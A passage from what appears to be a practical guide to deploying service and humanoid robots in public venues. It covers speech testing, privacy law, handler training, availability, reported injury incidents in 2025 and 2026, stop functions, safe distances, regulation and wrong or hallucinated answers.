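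To test the site, someone stands where a visitor would and asks the robot 20 prepared questions, once in the busiest hour and once in a quiet one. The team counts how many questions the robot hears correctly and times its replies. If the robot hears 18 correctly in the quiet hour and 11 in the busy one, a better microphone or a different spot in the hall may help more than a better language model.

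### What the robot records

A robot's camera may capture everyone in view, including people who do not want to talk to it, and its microphone can pick up conversations in the queue. The software may then store pictures, audio, transcripts and the time of each exchange. Where outside companies supply parts of the software, as in the Osaka mall trial, visitors' questions can also pass through their systems.

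Developers can avoid some of this by not recording video and by processing sensor data locally, as Blair and colleagues did with their church robot. They contrast their robot with commercial ones that record by default, such as the hospital robot Moxi. The head of Moxi's maker has said that the company collected 140 terabytes of operational data from hospitals. Much of that data may not identify anyone, but a hospital should find out what it includes before signing a contract.

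Speech can reveal more sensitive information than appearance. Someone who asks a hospital robot the way to the cancer clinic reveals something about their own health or a relative's. If the robot records the question along with their face or name, the hospital holds health information about an identifiable person.

Consent is hard to obtain in a public hall. Langedijk and colleagues recorded about two hundred interactions in the canteen and the lobby. They had to find everyone who had used the robot or appeared on camera, give them a form and explain it, often while several others were waiting. Some people who didn't want to take part ticked "no" for every statement, including the one that said participation was voluntary. When one person in a group refused and the others signed, the recording was hard to use.

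At the German care home, the researchers collected consent in advance from people on the floors where they planned to work, but relatives and residents from other floors, whose consent they did not have, also came by. The New York team asked for permission only after people had interacted with a robot, and did not ask passers-by. A US ethics rule for low-risk research allowed this, but the team warns that the rule may not apply elsewhere.

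**The main legal duties.** A researcher's consent form and an operator's legal ground for using personal data are separate things. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent is one possible ground among several. It suits a visitor who chooses to have a route sent by email better than a bystander who has walked past a camera. A private operator may be able to rely on its legitimate interests if the recording is necessary and people's own interests do not outweigh them. A public hospital will often need a different ground, such as its public task. Whichever ground applies, the operator has to:

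- tell people who is collecting their data, why, for how long and who else receives it
- collect and keep only what the purpose requires
- keep the data secure, and respond when people ask to see or delete it
- have a suitable contract with any company that handles the data on its behalf
- assess the risks in writing before starting high-risk processing, such as large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public area

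Stricter rules cover health data and the use of facial recognition to identify people. Laws outside the EU differ, so an airport in California or Osaka needs its own legal check.

**Signs that people will read.** Blair and colleagues put a large information sign beside their church robot. Some visitors read it and left without speaking to the robot, and while reading they put off others who might have used it. The team thinks the wording was too complex and says the sign wouldn't exist outside a research project. But operators covered by the GDPR normally have to inform people too if they collect personal data. They could place a sign to one side of the robot, where people can see it before they reach the camera, with one plain sentence and a code linking to the full notice. The sign can also say that a machine is speaking.

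Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos (2025), in *From Framework to Reliable Practice*, used the robot ARI as a receptionist at a Norwegian college. To limit data collection, they covered its cameras and made entering a name and email address optional. They stored these details on the robot and deleted them on request. Of the 35 staff and students who tried it, about 85 percent responded positively on privacy and 90 percent on GDPR compliance.

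These volunteers had received an information sheet, and they could judge only what they saw and read. The task was also easier than answering questions in a terminal, because ARI presented slides and videos and took no spoken input. A robot that has to hear travellers' questions cannot work with its microphone covered. Its operator can still delete the audio as soon as it is transcribed, and delete transcripts after a few days unless someone needs them to investigate a fault. In the ARI study, accessibility had the lowest rating, about 61 percent positive. Participants said the screen was at an awkward height for wheelchair users and noted the lack of speech input and sign language.

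### Training handlers and writing down what to do

Thompson wrote two guides for the handlers in the rotunda, one on starting the robot and one on troubleshooting, which let them fix simple problems on their own. Liang and colleagues also suggest giving handlers prepared answers to common questions, beginning with "What is the robot doing?", and giving the public a way to contact the team, for example to have their data removed.

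Handlers need to know when to stop trying. A tired receptionist who restarts a robot five times has lost half an hour and may have made the fault harder to diagnose. A sheet for a lobby robot could look like this:

| What the handler notices | What to do first | When to call for support |
|---|---|---|
| No reply to anyone | Check the network, restart once, ask a test question | If it happens again within an hour |
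| Slow replies | Show the map on the screen and send people to the desk | If it lasts more than 15 minutes |
| Many misheard questions | Check whether someone has moved or covered the microphone | If the test question still fails |
| A hot motor or a burning smell | Switch off, keep people away | Immediately, and do not restart |
| The same wrong answer twice | Block the topic or switch off speech | The same day |
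| A blow, a fall or a loose part | Switch off and inspect | Before anyone restarts it |

Some of the problems at the church have simple remedies. Blair and colleagues recommend fixing the microphone in place and labelling it to discourage handling. Some visitors also stepped into the cordoned-off area, which held the power supply and cables, to photograph the church. Visitors will keep doing this if the robot stands in front of the best view, so it helps to watch where people take pictures before choosing its spot.

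The handler's job can also be unpleasant. Liang and colleagues recommend giving handlers regular breaks and preparing them for violence from bystanders. A handler who is alone with the robot in a crowded mall should know how to reach security and be allowed to shut the robot down without asking anyone.

### How often the robot is working

Availability is the share of opening hours during which the robot can do its job. If a robot runs for an average of 20 hours before a fault, and each fault takes 2 hours to clear, it is available for 20 of every 22 hours, or 91 percent. In a terminal that is open 18 hours a day, that means about 25 faults and 49 hours out of service in a 30-day month.

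Much of a two-hour outage may be spent waiting for a technician. Consider a robot that runs for 20 hours between faults, with a technician who takes 90 minutes to arrive and 30 minutes to fix each one. If a trained receptionist can do the same repair, availability rises to 20/20.5, or 98 percent. A more reliable robot that runs for 40 hours between faults but still has to wait for the technician reaches only 40/42, or 95 percent.

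Network and cloud failures add to the downtime caused by the robot's own faults. Suppose the robot works 90.9 percent of the time, the network 99 percent, and the cloud services for speech recognition and language 99.5 percent each. If the failures are independent, everything works at once about 89 percent of the time (0.909 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.995). A supplier that promises 99 percent availability may be counting only the hours when the robot is switched on.

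An average can also hide faults that occur when the robot is most needed. Thompson's motor overheated because of a crowd, and crowds also add noise and use up network capacity. A mall robot that is out of service for two hours on a Saturday afternoon will miss far more people than one that is out for two hours on a Tuesday morning. The operator should record the time of each fault and estimate how many visitors it affected.

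Operators need to schedule time for charging. Pepper's specified battery life is about 12 hours in a shop, which would leave six hours uncovered in a terminal open 18 hours a day. Batteries also lose capacity as they age. A stationary robot can run on mains power if the cable is out of people's way.

A robot that loses its network connection can still show a stored map and tell visitors where to find a person, but a moving robot also has to stop. In early tests of the New York bins, the motor controller kept carrying out the last command, so a robot that went out of range just before the order to stop would keep going. The team added a timer to the motor controller that shut off the motors after one second without a signal. Langedijk and colleagues had the opposite problem with a wireless emergency stop, which halted their robot whenever its connection dropped.

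### Children who block or hit the robot

Children can stop a working robot from doing its job. *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues, 2015) addressed this problem in a Japanese mall, where children swore at a robot, repeatedly blocked its way and sometimes kicked and punched it.

To find out why children abused a robot in a shopping mall, researchers observed the mall for 13 days and interviewed children who had seriously abused it, including through physical contact. They obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged five to nine. Most had abused the robot because they were curious about its reactions or enjoyed abusing it. Most also considered it humanlike, and about half believed it could perceive what they were doing.

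The interviews covered only children who had already behaved badly, so they can't be used to estimate what share of young visitors do. But they give reason to doubt that making a robot seem more alive, or having it complain when hit, would deter a child who is hitting it to see what it will do.

A robot may discourage abuse better by reacting in a less interesting way. One team designed a robot that withdraws its head and limbs into a shell and stops interacting for a while. In an early evaluation, this reduced abuse and kept children engaged, as long as the robot stayed in its shell for a suitable time. Brščić and colleagues had their robot get away instead. A fixed robot cannot do this, and a wheeled robot in a crowd has to avoid running into other people as it leaves.

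In another mall study, children quickly surrounded a robot when other people, especially adults, were using it. A handler nearby can step in before play turns rough. At the concert hall, a researcher had to keep a group of children from pressing the robot's emergency stop button. The button must stay easy to reach, so the operator will have to accept some unnecessary stops.

Adults also mistreat robots. In the church, the robot, which spoke with a female-sounding voice, ended a conversation with a group that kept going off topic, and one of them called it "a whore". In 2015, a man in Tokyo who was angry about the service damaged a Pepper. An operator can log insults as well as blows, since staff nearby have to listen to the abuse.

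### Weak security

A public robot is a networked computer with a camera, a microphone and often motors, placed where strangers can touch it. An intruder could listen to visitors, change the directions on its screen or, if the intruder can reach the motor controls, move it. If the robot has an exposed USB port or a maintenance menu protected only by a simple code, someone in the lobby might be able to break in without using the network.

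A robot needs the same basic security precautions as other connected equipment. The operator should change default passwords, install updates, close unused ports and keep the robot on a network separate from patient records or flight systems. The manufacturer's remote access should be logged and limited to named people. Oruma and colleagues used an encrypted connection, a firewall and restrictions on what software could run.

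In one study, about 85 percent of participants rated the cybersecurity of the robot ARI positively, but visitors can't see whether a firewall works. Only a technical test can show that, repeated after major updates and ideally run by someone other than the supplier. Operators should also ask how long the maker will provide security updates, because weaknesses discovered after the updates stop won't be fixed.

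### Pepper and the end of support

Pepper was among the best-known social robots in public places, and its history shows how quickly support can become uncertain. The Japanese group SoftBank bought the French robotics company Aldebaran in 2012 and introduced Pepper in June 2014. SoftBank promoted it as the first robot with "a heart". When Pepper went on general sale a year later, the first 1,000 units sold out in a minute.

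SoftBank struggled to deliver what it had promised with Pepper. According to Fortune (2021), French engineers reportedly clashed with managers in Tokyo, partly over complaints that the software was unwieldy. Pepper's main selling point, its "emotion engine", switched between states too quickly and unnaturally. SoftBank executives said that people often asked whether the robot could vacuum, and in 2018 the company introduced a floor-cleaning robot. That year, an Edinburgh supermarket removed its Pepper within a week because background noise kept the robot from picking up questions properly and customers preferred to ask the staff.

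SoftBank stopped assembling Pepper in August 2020 because unsold robots were piling up, but this became public only in June 2021. In The Star's *SoftBank halts production of US$1,800 Pepper humanoid robot* (2021), a spokeswoman said that production might resume. But in Nussey's *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*, two sources said that restarting would be costly, and one said that SoftBank had made only 27,000 robots. Aldebaran later said that 17,000 Peppers had been sold, which may reflect a different way of counting.

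Aldebaran filed for bankruptcy in February 2025, according to *Boston Dynamics spinoff looks to build robots for entertainment* (Popa, 2026). Reports disagree about what happened next. Popa writes that in June the company went into receivership, which can still lead to a rescue, while Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that it had entered judicial liquidation, which shuts a company down.

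RobotLAB, which services thousands of Aldebaran's robots, then reassured customers that a "well-capitalized group" was buying the technology and would launch a company called NAO Robotics SA. RobotLAB's own business depended on people continuing to use these robots. In July, the Chinese security technology company Maxvision bought the core assets behind Nao and Pepper. According to The Robot Report's *Maxvision buys core robot assets of Aldebaran, including Nao and Pepper* (2025), the company promised to keep the product lines and customer support in place.

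Maxtronics, Maxvision's new French company, says it was created on 28 August 2025 to continue Nao's development, sales and customer support. That description does not mention Pepper, so operators who still have a Pepper should ask Maxtronics in writing about parts, repairs and security updates.

An operator buying a robot today can get some protection by negotiating for spare parts in advance, a copy of the site's questions and answers in a format another robot can use, and the right to have a third party repair the machine. It should also find out what the robot could still do if the maker's servers shut down, and test this by disconnecting the robot from the internet for an hour. Language model suppliers also retire old versions, so the contract should require enough notice of any replacement for the operator to retest the robot's answers before visitors hear them.

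## Preventing physical injury

A motor fault or a lost connection can injure someone if the robot has arms, wheels or legs, but is only a nuisance if the robot is a talking head on a table. The press reported several injuries and near misses in 2025 and 2026, mostly from humanoids dancing or doing martial arts for a crowd. An airport or hospital that only needs a robot to answer visitors' questions can avoid most of these dangers by choosing one that cannot kick or lose its balance.

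### Ways a robot can hurt someone

A robot's moving arm or leg can hit anyone within reach. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in western China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, identifies the robot as probably a G1 from the Chinese maker Unitree (*Incident 1536*). *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) gives the G1's weight as roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and the torque of its joints as over 100 newton metres. At the end of a leg 0.6 metres long, that torque produces a force of about 170 newtons, the weight of a 17-kilogram object. A kick can do more damage than a steady push because the leg is already moving fast when it lands.

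Both walking and wheeled robots can run into people. In February 2026, a humanoid about 1.6 metres tall left its planned path during a show in a Chengdu mall and knocked over an elderly spectator, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026). The AI Incident Database lists a wheeled security robot that rolled over a child in a mall in 2016.

A humanoid robot from the Chinese company XPeng fell on a stage in Shenzhen, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns*. Summaries in the OECD's incident monitor are machine-written, so they are better for finding incidents than for establishing what happened.

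A fall can release far more energy than a slow collision. A 35-kilogram robot walking at 1 metre per second has a kinetic energy of ½ × 35 × 1² = 17.5 joules. If it topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.6 metres, gravity adds 35 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 206 joules, nearly twelve times as much.

A robot's elbows, neck and hands have gaps that close as they move and can trap fingers. Children are at risk because they like to hold a robot's hand, and some robots are designed for hand contact. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) describes a restaurant robot in Cupertino, California, that can shake hands and give high-fives. The maker can cover these gaps, make them too narrow for a child's finger, or make them wide enough not to crush it.

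A robot can cause an injury without touching anyone. TechSpot reported that police in Macau escorted a robot away after it startled an elderly woman. She was not injured, but someone on crutches who jumps back from a robot could fall. A robot that draws a crowd can also block the way. In a corridor 2.4 metres wide, a robot taking up 0.6 metres and a crowd taking up 1.2 metres leave only 0.6 metres, too narrow for most wheelchairs and for any hospital bed.

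### Why cutting the power can make a robot fall

An ordinary emergency stop cuts power to the motors. This usually works on a robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base, because the brakes hold the wheels and the base keeps the body upright. A legged robot stays upright only while its software measures the body's tilt and adjusts the torque at the ankles, knees and hips. Without power, its joints can go slack and it may collapse, with no way to control the direction of the fall. The emergency stop could therefore injure a child standing beside the robot.

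Machine designers distinguish three categories of stop:

| Stop | What happens | Effect on a legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | The motors lose power at once | It will probably fall |
| Category 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt, then the motors lose power | It can sit or kneel first |
| Category 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt and the motors keep their power | It goes on balancing on the spot |

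A legged robot can fall if its power is cut suddenly, so in a public place it needs a controlled stop (category 1 or 2). Both categories depend on the software and sensors that may have caused the problem, and a robot with a failed knee motor may be unable to kneel. Handlers therefore still need a way to cut the power as a last resort, and the floor has to be clear around the robot to a distance of at least its full height. During a rehearsal or a stage show, an overhead harness can catch the robot if it falls.

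The same problem arises when a robot loses its connection. On a legged robot, a timer like the one on the New York rubbish bins would have to trigger a controlled stop instead of shutting off the motors.

Before signing a contract, an operator can ask the supplier to demonstrate every stop function on an empty floor while the robot is standing, walking and halfway through its fastest movement. If the supplier is unwilling to press the stop button during a dance, handlers shouldn't have to rely on it in a crowded mall.

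### The incidents of 2025 and 2026

The most serious injury among the reported incidents happened on 12 November 2025 at the science museum in Xiangyang, in Hubei, China. A kindergarten group was standing around a Unitree humanoid when the robot took two steps forward, spun round and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. The news service 紫牛新闻 reports in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) that she lost one front tooth at once and three more baby teeth later, two of them during treatment because the kick had damaged her gum. She needed three stitches in her face and, by August 2026, had had five laser treatments for the scar.

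The museum said the handler had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. It called the session a training rehearsal, not a scheduled public show, but the girl's mother said the group had come specifically to see the robot perform. She also said that there was no barrier, warning line or attendant, and that the family asked for the handler's training records and the robot's logs but received neither. The company that ran the robot for the museum later confirmed a settlement but would not disclose the terms, according to the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網, in *5歲女童遭機器人「爆頭迴旋踢」！噴血慘斷4顆牙 官方證實：宇樹機器人* (2026).

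A video from a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino shows a dancing humanoid robot sending plates and chopsticks flying, but accounts of the cause conflict. An employee said that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance, according to Ngo, who cites The Mercury News. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* reports that Haidilao told NBC News the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". Min (2026), in *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*, quotes the chain as saying that the robot was closer to a table than usual because a guest had requested it.

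Both accounts may be true, because a robot that is working properly can still run the wrong routine in the wrong place. Whether this counts as a malfunction makes little difference to the people at the table.

In Shaanxi province, a dancing robot's arm hit a boy in the face on 21 March 2026. NDTV calls the event a public dance demonstration, while the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* places it in a shopping mall. The OECD summary attributes the blow to the robot's failure to detect the child, but it gives no evidence that the dance routine used any sensor to detect people, so the routine may have run without one.

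At a university in Xi'an in April, a humanoid robot moved towards a student during a joint performance and closed its arms around her, but she was unhurt. Rediff's *Robot's Unexpected Hug Sparks AI Safety Debate In China* (2026) reports that a staff member blamed a program malfunction, while the company that supplied the robot blamed radio interference from drones at the venue. The company had an interest in blaming the venue, and no published logs supported either explanation.

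The evidence is weakest for an incident at a festival in Tianjin in February 2025, when a Unitree H1 lurched at someone who had held out a hand. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* mentions a programming or sensor error but does not identify who found it. The word "attacks" in the title also suggests intent, for which there is no evidence.

| Place and date | Robot | Activity | Injury | Barrier | Stated cause | Source |
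|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin, February 2025 | Unitree H1 | Festival appearance | None reported | No information | Programming or sensor error | OECD |
| Xiangyang museum, November 2025 | Unitree humanoid | Martial arts | Four baby teeth lost, three stitches | None, according to the family | Handler misjudged the distance | 紫牛新闻 |
| Chengdu mall, February 2026 | Humanoid, about 1.6 m | Show | Bruising | None | Robot left its path, reason unknown | 中国新闻周刊 |
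| Cupertino restaurant, reported March 2026 | Humanoid, apparently an AgiBot X2 | Dance | None reported | No information | Too little space, or the wrong dance | Min; Ngo |
| Shaanxi, 21 March 2026 | Probably Unitree G1 | Dance | Blow to the face, severity unclear | Cordon | No detection of the child, according to a machine-written summary | NDTV; OECD |
| Xi'an university, April 2026 | Humanoid | Dance with students | None | None between robot and performers | Program fault or drone interference | Rediff |
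| Urumqi park, 1 June 2026 | Probably Unitree G1 | Martial arts | Kick to the abdomen, not serious | None | Not established | AI Incident Database |

At least five of these seven robots were dancing or doing martial arts, and none is known to have been giving information. The table is therefore poor evidence of the injury risk from a greeter such as José at San José's airport. It is much more useful for judging the risk from a dancing humanoid, which a mall might hire for its opening day.

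These incidents can't be used to calculate how dangerous such robots are per hour, because nobody records the total hours they operate. Seven incidents would be alarming in 10,000 hours of shows, but in a million hours they would amount to one every 143,000 hours. Operating hours are probably growing fast. 中国新闻周刊 cites market researchers who put China's robot rental market at about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and expected it to pass 10 billion in 2026. If operating hours grew as much, injuries could rise tenfold even if no robot became more dangerous.

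The number of injuries is uncertain too. The girl in Xiangyang was hurt nine months before her case became widely known. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* appears in the monitor under August 2026, so a count based on the monitor's dates would put her injury in the wrong year. Cases without a video or a determined parent may never reach the press. An operator can keep better data on its own robot by recording its running hours and every unintended contact, including those that hurt nobody.

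### How far away people should stand

A safe distance has to allow for how far a person and a robot can approach each other before the robot stops, how far its limbs reach and some margin for error. The sum is

distance = approach speed × time to stop + reach + margin.

Suppose someone walks briskly towards a robot, at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot takes 0.7 seconds to detect them and halt its limbs. In that time the person covers 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 metres. Adding 0.9 metres for reach and a margin of 0.3 metres gives a separation distance of about 2.3 metres.

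Small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Situation | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A person walks up to a robot that stays in place | 1.6 × 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.3 | 2.3 m |
| The robot also moves towards the person at 0.5 m/s | 2.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.3 | 2.7 m |
| The robot is 1.6 m tall and could fall over | 1.6 × 0.7 + 1.6 + 0.3 | 3.0 m |
| A child runs up at 3 m/s | 3.0 × 0.7 + 0.9 + 0.3 | 3.3 m |
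| A handler needs 2 seconds to stop the robot | 1.6 × 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.3 | 4.4 m |

If a handler has to unlock a phone and find the right button, stopping the robot might take ten seconds, and the required clearance would be more than 17 metres. Few malls have that much room to spare, so the practical options are a faster stop or a barrier that people cannot walk through.

When people stand behind a solid barrier, only the robot's speed counts as the approach speed. If a faulty robot walks at 1 metre per second and a handler needs 2 seconds to stop it, the barrier should be at least 2 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 3.2 metres from the edge of the performance area. Measuring from the middle of that area would leave too little distance when the robot dances near the edge.

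These figures are illustrative. An operator should measure the reach and stopping time of its own robot, fitted with any costume or prop it will use, and should use the longest stopping time measured. The calculation also leaves out anything the robot might throw or knock loose, such as the plates in Cupertino.

None of these distances suits a conversation, because people come within about a metre of a robot to ask it something. A robot that talks to people therefore has to be safe when they can touch it, so it should gesture slowly and weakly and not walk while anyone is close. If the same humanoid also dances, it needs a separate show mode that a handler can start only once the area is clear.

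### What the safeguards would have changed

Nobody can rerun these incidents with better precautions, but the accounts give some idea of which ones would have helped.

| Safeguard | Where it might have helped | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Solid barrier at a calculated distance | Xiangyang, Chengdu, Urumqi | Cannot protect people who perform with the robot |
| No fast movement near children | Xiangyang, Shaanxi, Urumqi | Depends on the handler following the rule, unless the software enforces it |
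| Limits on speed and force | Milder blows in Xiangyang, Shaanxi and Urumqi | A heavy robot can still knock someone over |
| Sensors that detect people and stop the movement | Chengdu, Shaanxi, Xi'an | Blind spots, and a robot on one leg cannot stop instantly |
| Handler with a stop control | Cupertino, perhaps Chengdu | Usually too slow to prevent the first blow |
| Rehearsal on site with all other equipment running | Xi'an, if interference was the cause | Finds only the faults that occur that day |

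A barrier helps only if it is far enough from the robot. The robot in Shaanxi performed inside a cordoned-off area and still hit a child. A rope or a line of tape shows adults where to stand, but a toddler can walk under it and a robot can walk through it. Solid barriers also have to withstand a collision. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* describes humanoids losing control and crashing into barriers in August 2026, causing only property damage.

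Speed matters more than weight in a collision because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Halving an arm's speed cuts its energy to a quarter, while halving its weight cuts it only to half. The maker can limit speed and force in the motor controller, below the software that chooses the gestures, so that a wrong command cannot exceed the limits. Strict limits prevent fast, acrobatic movements, which a robot at an information desk does not need. Padding also helps, though it adds weight and can hide a pinch point.

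**Detecting people.** A pre-programmed dance may continue regardless of who is nearby. Gao Huan of Chongqing Normal University told a Chinese outlet that stage robots typically follow such scripts, so a person who steps out of place can end up in the way. Rediff and *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) both report that, for Gao, the important question about Xi'an was why the robot could still touch someone after it began behaving abnormally. A separate sensor that stops the routine when someone comes too near would work whether the fault was in the program or the radio link.

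A handler with a stop button can prevent a second kick more reliably than the first, because a kick takes only a fraction of a second. Preventing even the second kick takes preparation. In Cupertino, one employee held the robot from behind while trying to open its control app. Two more joined in, and all three had to keep ducking its arms. American Bazaar suggests that the robot may have had an emergency switch that the staff did not know how to use. In Shaanxi, the robot continued its routine after handlers pulled it away.

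Someone steering a robot cannot easily watch the audience too. In Xiangyang, the handler was controlling the robot when it kicked the girl. An amusement park manager quoted under a pseudonym in 中国新闻周刊 assigns both an operator and a safety officer to every show. All the park's staff are trained, and four of them regularly operate the robot. Staff must clear people away before the robot makes any large movement, and it may not make large, fast movements while interacting with children.

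The manager also said that other venues may be less careful because one leading maker's humanoid cost 99,000 yuan by 2025, anyone can easily learn the remote control, and some people buy a robot only because they expect to make money from it. Most venues' safeguards depend entirely on self-discipline, according to the manager.

**Locking unsuitable routines.** If the employee's account of the Cupertino incident is right, one wrong tap started the robot's vigorous dance. The supplier could have removed that dance or protected it with a code. This costs almost nothing and suits any robot that comes with movements meant for a stage. After the incident, the restaurant stationed the robot near its entrance to greet customers, which keeps it away from hot food but puts it where everybody has to walk past.

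### Robots that move among people

A guide robot has to share the floor with everyone else, so a barrier cannot be used to keep people away from it. Its navigation software uses a map of the walls and fixed furniture, while laser scanners or depth cameras detect objects that are not on the map. The software tracks which of these objects are moving, estimates where they will be in the next second or two, and plans a path that keeps some distance from each person. A simpler safety system should run separately and stop the wheels if anything comes too close, even when the planning software has made a mistake.

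A sensor's height affects what it misses. A laser scanner at shin level detects legs, but it may miss a table top, an outstretched arm or the handle of a suitcase. Glass doors and mirrors can also cause false readings. Before opening, the team can test the robot with a pushchair, a walking frame, a suitcase on its side and a child-sized dummy, approaching from every direction.

A robot programmed to keep a metre away from everyone may find no free path through a busy terminal and stop in the middle of the flow. Allowing a smaller gap will get it through, but people will have to step aside. It is usually better to keep the robot out of the busiest places or run it at quieter times.

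People may be uncomfortable with a robot long before it is close enough to hit them. In *Influences on Proxemic Behaviors in Human-Robot Interaction* (2009), Takayama and Pantofaru measured how much space 30 people kept between themselves and a robot. Those who had owned pets or had experience with robots kept less space. Engineers who set a robot's distances have a lot of experience with robots, so a distance that feels comfortable to them may be too close for a first-time visitor. This small, controlled experiment is a weak guide to the right distance in a hospital, where people may also be in pain or unsteady on their feet.

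A moving robot will alarm fewer people if it approaches from where they can see it, slows down early and makes a quiet sound as it moves. It should also avoid stopping directly in front of someone sitting or lying down, who can't easily move away. Complaints like those about the New York bins are useful evidence because a count of collisions alone would miss them.

### What standards and laws require

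The closest international standard is ISO 13482, published in 2014, which covers personal care robots. These include mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person and robots that carry one, but not toys, medical devices or industrial robots. The maker must assess hazards such as collisions and instability and reduce the risks. A robot that greets travellers in an airport fits these categories only loosely, and the standard does not specify how far children in a mall should stand from a dancing humanoid. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more generally, so a buyer should ask which edition a certificate refers to and which uses of the robot it covers.

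ISO has also been working on a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that fall over unless they actively balance. It directly addresses the problem with the emergency stop, but it is for industrial robots. A factory can train everyone who comes near the robot and keep everyone else out, which an airport can't do.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and applies to machines placed on the market from that date. Most of its duties fall on the maker, who has to assess the risks, build in protection and document both. The regulation covers contact with moving parts and the psychological stress that working with a machine may cause, and it requires protection against tampering with safety-related software. Where a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, an outside body has to check the machine.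 A language model that only composes replies does not perform a safety function, but if its output can start large arm movements, the maker has to include this in the risk assessment.

A compliant robot can still hurt someone if the operator uses it in a way the maker did not intend. A compliance mark does not stop a handler from starting a kicking routine in front of a kindergarten group, for example. Preventing such misuse depends on the venue's own safety duties, and who pays after an injury is a separate legal question.

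Six of the seven incidents happened in China. The amusement park manager said that in August 2026 the country still had no common standard for robot shows, and that it was unclear how far away children should stand or whether an operator needed a licence. Experts told 中国新闻周刊 they wanted safety assessments before robots enter public places, a duty to report accidents, and common standards for training operators.

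Supervisors in San Mateo County, California, approved a resolution on commercial humanoids in August 2026 that called for permits, emergency kill switches and fire safety measures, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). The supervisor behind it was particularly worried about lithium-ion battery fires, which none of the seven incidents involved. In September the board voted 4-0 to advance an ordinance for the county's unincorporated areas, as The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026) reports.

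The ordinance would cover battery-powered robots that use cameras or sensors and operate with some autonomy where workers or the public can go. Businesses would have to disclose information about safety and the manufacturer. The ordinance was still awaiting final adoption when TechSpot published *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026). The Cupertino restaurant is in a neighbouring county, so these rules would not have applied to it. San Francisco's airport is in unincorporated San Mateo County, but the city of San Francisco owns it, so an operator there would need legal advice on whose permit to get.

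If a kill switch rule requires only a button that cuts the power, a legged robot can comply and still fall on the person who presses the button. A better rule would require the robot to reach a stable position before the power is cut, and require the supplier to prove this in a test.

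## Testing whether the robot answers correctly

Even a physically safe robot can give wrong answers, such as directing a patient to the wrong building. A supplier's demonstration reveals little about this risk, because the person asking the questions usually knows what the robot can answer and how to speak to it. The operator needs to know how often the robot gives ordinary visitors wrong answers, and whether the mistakes come from the microphone, the database or the language model, since each needs a different fix.

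### How conversations fail

Many wrong answers begin with a misheard question. If the speech recogniser transcribes "gate 34" as "gate 24", the language model may give correct information about the wrong gate. Names are especially difficult. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (Axelsson, Reimann and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient-interview robot that began by asking for the user's name and repeatedly failed to recognise the names of its developer and several international colleagues. The same weakness would affect destination names at an airport and doctors' names at a hospital.

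In a group, a robot must also work out who is speaking and to whom. *Socially Pertinent Robots in Gerontological Healthcare* (Alameda-Pineda, Addlesee and colleagues, 2024) reports that an early version of a hospital robot replied to everything it heard, so patients and their companions could not talk to each other without interruption. What a remark means can also depend on who says it. If the robot hears "I think it is London" and then "Yeah, London", one person may be repeating a guess or two people may be agreeing. At the Osaka Expo, the android ERICA avoided part of the problem because its two visitors sat in fixed places and it mostly dealt with one at a time. Lala and colleagues still list working out whom a speaker is addressing as a task for future systems.

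A robot can also cut people off or leave them waiting in silence. *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) names response time and interruption rate as the two common measures. An operator should ask for both, because a supplier can shorten the response time by letting the robot interrupt more people.

A robot that hears correctly may still give a useless reply. Axelsson and colleagues describe an older person in a rest home who told a robot about a holiday. The robot talked for about ten seconds and ended with a question about cultural landmarks. The person said "Huh?" and changed the subject. In a supermarket, a robot recommended a wine but could not say where it was on the shelves, and the frustrated customer chose another bottle.

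Hallucinations are harder to notice because the conversation seems normal. While testing a robot for public transport, one team gave a language model background information about their experiment. When someone asked who the researchers were, the robot gave names and email addresses of people who did not exist. Axelsson and colleagues point out that passengers could not have known this. When visitors told the hospital robot that they were hungry, it directed them to the café but also made up an instruction to fast before their appointment. An older patient who believed it might have skipped a meal for no reason.

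### Why an old gate number sounds right

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, choosing words that fit the text so far. After "Your flight leaves from", "gate 24" and "gate 31" fit equally well, so the right choice depends on the information the software supplies with the question. If that information is out of date, the reply may name the wrong gate and will be just as fluent.

Suppose a flight to Oslo moves from gate 24 to gate 31 at 14:20, and a traveller asks about it at 14:25. The answer depends on what the robot's software can look up:

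- With no flight data, the model may admit that it does not know, or it may invent a gate.
- With a copy of that morning's schedule, it will say gate 24.
- With a live feed, it will say gate 31, provided that the change has reached the feed.

If the robot gives a wrong answer because it relies on the morning's schedule, the model has still repeated an approved record, as its developers intended. A more capable model would give the same answer.

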